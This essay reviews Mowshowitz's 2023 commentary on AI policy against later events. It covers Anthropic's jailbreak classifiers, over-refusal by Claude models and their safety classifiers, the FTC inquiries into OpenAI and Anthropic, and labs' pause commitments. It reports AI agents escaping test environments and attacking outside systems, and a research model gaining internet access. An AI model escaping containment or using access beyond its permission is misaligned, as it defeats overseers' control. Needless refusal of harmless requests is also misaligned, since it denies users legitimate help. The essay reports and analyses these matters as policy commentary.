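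But Anthropic rejects the conclusion that a dangerous model must be immune to jailbreaks. It tries to make jailbreaks narrow or difficult, and it monitors use so that it can shut down the ones that succeed. Anthropic complained that if governments recalled models over every narrow jailbreak, new releases would stop across the industry.

For hacking, this is a reasonable answer to Mowshowitz, and the early evidence was favorable, since testers had found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 by the end of June. But that covers only three weeks, the model was unavailable for most of that time, and nearly all of the evidence comes from the company selling it. The answer is much weaker for the danger he cares about most, because a strategy that expects some attacks to get through is no use when even one success is too many. Classifiers also protect only the copies that Anthropic runs. Anthropic concedes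 in the system card that a determined and very capable state might gain access to the unprotected model's biological abilities, for example by stealing the model.

### Claude 2.1, Claude 3 and retirement

In November 2023, Anthropic updated Claude 2 to Claude 2.1, which made the full context window of 200,000 tokens, or about 150,000 words, available. Anthropic's *Claude 2.1 Model Card Appendix* acknowledges that long context windows were unreliable at first and that models sometimes missed information in the middle of a text. Claude 2.1 gave 30% fewer wrong answers to questions about long documents and was three to four times less likely to conclude wrongly that a document supported a claim. When asked for obscure facts from memory, it more often answered that it wasn't sure.

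Anthropic's *Model Card Claude 3 Addendum* reports that Claude 2.1's recall of information from long texts was 94.5% overall and 92.7% at the full 200,000 tokens. That is good enough for a summary, but a lawyer using it to find one clause in a contract might miss it.

Claude 3, released in March 2024, refused harmless requests less often than earlier models. Anthropic was still using constitutional AI, with mostly the principles it had published in May 2023, so neither the method nor those principles can have made excessive refusals inevitable. This is some evidence about Mowshowitz's suspicion, but he had blamed the details of the implementation, and those may well have changed.

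The problem returned in a different form with Fable 5. The model itself rarely refused harmless requests in the areas Anthropic tested, but many users complained that the classifiers around it blocked too much.

Anthropic retired Claude 2 and Claude 2.1 in July 2025, two years after Claude 2's release. By then Claude 2 was long out of date. Even Haiku, the smallest and cheapest Claude 3 model, matched or beat it on most text tasks.

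## The FTC investigates OpenAI, and Mowshowitz says what he wants from AI companies

On 13 July 2023, the day AI #20 came out, The Washington Post published a 20-page civil investigative demand that the FTC had just sent to OpenAI. Such a demand is a legally binding request for documents and written answers. It is not an accusation of wrongdoing, and the FTC can send one without going to court.

### What the FTC wanted to know

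The FTC was investigating whether OpenAI had engaged in unfair or deceptive practices that involved privacy or data security, or that put consumers at risk of harm, including harm to their reputations. Such practices fall under Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and its benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh that injury.

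Hamilton (2023), in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI probed by FTC*, summed up the case as being about scraping public data and publishing false information. The FTC asked OpenAI to describe in detail its training data and how it had obtained it. The agency also requested every complaint that ChatGPT had made false or disparaging statements about people, and an account of what OpenAI did to reduce made-up answers. It asked about a March 2023 bug that had shown some users the titles of other people's chats and exposed payment details of about 1.2% of the subscribers active during a nine-hour period. It also asked how OpenAI assessed risks before a release, and when it had held back a model because of them.

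A nonprofit, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, had complained to the FTC about OpenAI on 30 March. It called GPT-4 biased, deceptive and a risk to privacy and public safety, and asked the agency to stop further commercial releases of OpenAI's models until they met federal guidelines. The FTC didn't say whether this complaint led to the investigation, and its demand for documents didn't stop OpenAI from releasing models.

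OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied on Twitter that he was disappointed the request had started with a leak, which he said did not help build trust. He said he was confident that OpenAI followed the law, and he promised to cooperate. He said the company had spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer after its initial training, and that it designed its systems to learn about the world, not private individuals. He also pointed to the cap on investors' profits, which he said limited the incentive to chase unlimited returns. OpenAI gave up that cap when it restructured in October 2025.

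### Documented safety and actual safety

In *AI #21*, Mowshowitz was hostile to the demand. He argued that no language model can satisfy an agency that treats every bad result as an offense and gives no credit for the benefits, because all models make mistakes. His main complaint was about the incentives for AI companies. One question asked how far OpenAI had monitored, investigated and responded to false statements about individuals, including details of its automated detection, human reviewers and complaints policy. Mowshowitz thought a company that expects such questions will design safety procedures that sound good on paper, whether or not they make anything safer. It will also learn that investigating a fault creates records, and that it may be better off not noticing. Apart from imposing an expense, the demand did nothing to stop anyone from building a dangerous frontier model.

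Arvind Narayanan, the Princeton computer scientist who had criticized Code Interpreter's interface, approved of the same questions. He noticed that most of the hundreds were about OpenAI's processes and few were about technical details. He thought this was a helpful way to understand safety, which depends on what a company's people do as well as on the model.

Mowshowitz's complaint about ignored benefits is his weakest, at least as a description of the law, because the FTC must weigh benefits when it tests for unfairness, though not when it tests for deception. Narayanan also makes a good point that nobody can tell from a model alone whether anyone reads the complaints about it. Mowshowitz had made a similar point a week earlier, when he asked whether anybody had read the Claude 2 answers that an automated grader had passed. That question is about Anthropic's process, and only the company's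 records could answer it.

The incentive problem is real, though. Radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI in 2023 after ChatGPT falsely said he had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because it had warned users about such errors and worked to reduce them. Those efforts may well have been good, but the ruling shows that a company benefits from being able to prove it made them. Whether it also benefits from not knowing its own faults depends on how the regulator treats companies that find theirs. The FTC offered OpenAI no protection for reporting its own faults, whereas US pilots can usually avoid a penalty for an accidental violation if they promptly report it to a confidential system run by NASA.

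The FTC's chair, Lina Khan, had said that "there is no AI exemption to the laws on the books." She was right, but that doesn't address Mowshowitz's complaint, which was about what enforcement would reward. At a House hearing on the day the story broke, Khan said that the agency's enforcement didn't focus on libel and that it looked for substantial injury to people. Her answer left unclear what the FTC could do about a chatbot that makes up a crime and accuses someone who has never used it.

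### What became of the investigation

No charges, settlement or closure in the FTC's 2023 investigation appears to have become public by December 2026. The agency often closes investigations without announcing it, so this one may have ended years ago.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a review of all FTC investigations begun under the previous administration, to ensure that none relied on theories of liability that would "unduly burden AI innovation". That covered the OpenAI case. The FTC published no list of what it dropped, but in December 2025 it cited the plan when it canceled an order against Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. Andrew Ferguson, who had become chair that January, had opposed the Rytr case as a commissioner in 2024 because it held a toolmaker responsible for what customers might do with a tool that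 also had honest uses. In the OpenAI case, ChatGPT itself made the false statements, so we can't infer from his objection how he would have judged it.

In September 2025 the FTC ordered OpenAI and six other companies to explain how they tested and monitored companion chatbots for harm to children and teenagers. It issued the orders under its power to study an industry without alleging lawbreaking, so this inquiry was separate from the 2023 one.

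A third inquiry began in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). The FTC confirmed it on 30 September. The day before, technology leaders had signed an agreement at the White House to regulate themselves, as Ruberry (2026) noted in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*. On 14 October the FTC sent new demands to OpenAI and Anthropic, each more than 50 pages long. A source told Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, that the agency wanted records of security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, and planned to make top executives testify. OpenAI promised to "engage constructively", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*. The same day, eight states sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users, including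 children, about the safety of ChatGPT.

Mowshowitz's objection that the FTC was ignoring frontier models is weaker against this inquiry, because some of the incidents involved unreleased models that had hacked websites. But the FTC is still using consumer protection law, which lets it punish a company for misleading customers about safety. It is much less clear that the FTC can use that law to stop a company from training a model that no customer has seen. Curi writes that Ferguson thinks unsafe AI systems shouldn't be released, but withholding a system doesn't prevent harm that happens during testing.

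His worry about recorded faults looks stronger in 2026. After OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had escaped test environments and attacked outside systems, the FTC demanded the records. A company that had investigated less would have less to hand over. In October the Super Intelligence Force, a federal group that Ferguson co-chairs, partly addressed this problem by telling the whole industry to report incidents immediately and fix them. Hiding a known incident is now risky, but a company can still avoid trouble by not looking very hard for incidents.

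### International bodies for advanced AI

In AI #20, Mowshowitz discussed *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), a Google DeepMind paper by Lewis Ho and colleagues from several universities and companies, including OpenAI. The table sets out the four bodies they proposed.

| Body | What it would do | Existing model | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build expert agreement on opportunities and risks | The UN's climate panel | The science is young and changes quickly |
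| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety standards, help countries adopt them and perhaps check compliance | The international aviation and atomic energy agencies | Getting countries to join and submit to checks |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Spread access to advanced AI | Gavi, which supplies vaccines to poorer countries | The same systems can be misused |
| AI Safety Project | Give safety researchers computing power and access to models | CERN, the physics laboratory | It might draw researchers away from AI companies |

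Mowshowitz called the paper good as far as it went. He liked one argument for the governance organization that he thought was underrated, that international rules would also help companies by giving them one known standard to build to. For the safety project, he cared much more about who would run it than about the size of its budget, since he thought the money could easily end up funding useless work or, worse, making AI more capable.

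Mowshowitz thought the paper avoided the question of whether some systems are too dangerous to train at all. The answer affects what the governance organization would have to do. If technical checks are enough, it needs good tests and a way to keep models that fail them off the market. Otherwise, it has to know about large training runs before they start, so it must track the specialized chips they need. Ho and colleagues considered controls on such inputs, so their organization could perhaps have enforced a ban, but they didn't say when it should.

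Governments have come closest to building the first of the four bodies. An international panel of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, one of the paper's co-authors, published the first full International AI Safety Report in January 2025, and the UN General Assembly set up a 40-member scientific panel that August. No international organization can inspect or forbid a company's training run. China's rules for AI services, published in the same week as AI #20, covered socialist values, discrimination and intellectual property. Mowshowitz thought they would be prohibitively hard to meet if China enforced them.

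### What would improve his opinion of the companies

A week before AI #20, Julian Hazell asked on Twitter what OpenAI could feasibly do to improve people's opinion of it. Connor Leahy, who ran the London AI safety company Conjecture, replied with eight overlapping measures for OpenAI or any other leading developer. Mowshowitz said even some of these would convince him that a company was serious, but he would settle for much less.

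He also disagreed with Leahy about limits on autonomous agents built on models of GPT-4's level. Leahy considered such models dangerous already, and Mowshowitz mostly didn't. Mowshowitz thought people would eventually build the agents despite a ban, and that a longer delay would lead to a bigger sudden jump in what AI could do, so he preferred to find out what agents did while the models were weak. He asked for different things from each company.

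Mowshowitz wanted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to talk more openly about extinction risk and to call for serious restrictions on frontier models, or for something else that might work. Amodei had already signed a one-sentence public statement on extinction risk in May 2023, but Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was being quiet and incremental in a way that outsiders couldn't observe.

By late 2026 Amodei had done most of this. In September he said the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up. He warned that otherwise, within six to 12 months, AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet (Associated Press, *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers*, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing,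 place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

These are serious restrictions, and the power to block training addresses the question that Ho and colleagues left out. But Amodei opposes a general pause, and his proposals are not yet law. They also came more than three years after the request, by which time Anthropic's own agents had already attacked outside systems.

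Mowshowitz wanted a change in **OpenAI**'s approach to alignment, or at least more good discussion of it. He also wanted detailed, quantifiable statements of what would make the company stop advancing capabilities. In December 2023, OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework, which ties safety measures to levels of dangerous ability. The April 2025 version contains almost exactly the kind of number he wanted. If AI produced a new generation of models in about four weeks, a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and kept up that pace for several months, OpenAI would halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

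A company relying on this number would confirm the danger late. If it waited three months, it would go through about three generations of models in the meantime. OpenAI's second trigger, an AI agent that is better at research than human scientists, could come earlier but is harder to measure. The company also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, although it said it would first have to confirm that this didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

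According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model had gained limited internet access. It can now halt a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. Mowshowitz had asked when OpenAI would stop. The company says it will slow or stop when going ahead would pose "an unacceptable safety risk", which leaves the decision to its own judgment. People at the company still decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system, according to OpenAI's account in Fortune (2026).

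His other request was for a loud commitment to a culture of safety, ideally with an endorsement of "security mindset", the habit of assuming that a system will fail unless there is good reason to think otherwise. He said the first step was to admit there was a problem. For a while, the opposite happened. In May 2024 Jan Leike resigned from the Superalignment team and wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then dissolved the team. In *OpenAI #8*, Mowshowitz retells the account of a former member, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who said OpenAI had broken its promise to give the team a fifth of its computing power, a promise that had been key to recruiting people.

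The company's leaders sounded different by September 2026. Willison (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as saying that "racing forward at all costs" seems absurd once one understands how serious the stakes are. OpenAI also delayed a model launch that month over safety concerns. The delay and the pause are better evidence than the statement, because the company had to give something up. But OpenAI was also moving faster than ever. By mid-August, its research agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every day of human work, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

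Mowshowitz wanted **Google DeepMind** to stop publishing research that makes AI more capable. Elsewhere in AI #20 he gives the example of a DeepMind paper on distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. He couldn't understand why the company would speed up the whole field and give away a commercial advantage.

The commercial argument seems to have had more effect on Google. The Washington Post reported in May 2023 that Google would hold back some AI papers until it had turned the work into products. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind was delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months and had made it harder to get approval to publish. This gives Mowshowitz part of what he wanted, but a rule meant to protect Google's lead won't necessarily hold back the most dangerous results, and it could hold back useful safety findings that embarrass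 the company. DeepMind also still publishes some capabilities research. In May 2025 it described AlphaEvolve, a system that uses Gemini models to improve code and had shortened Gemini's training time by 1%.

He also wanted DeepMind to stop holding back in its public papers, and he hoped to win over Rohin Shah, whom he called its head of alignment. In April 2025 Shah and colleagues published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which treats existential risk as a clear example of the severe harm they want to prevent. The paper is blunter than the 2023 one on institutions, but it is mostly a research plan and doesn't call for limits on training.

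Finally, Mowshowitz wanted to be sure that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, would be in charge if the company faced a hard choice. Hassabis still runs DeepMind, but Google owns it, and outsiders have no good way to check whose decision would stand if he and Google disagreed about stopping a model.
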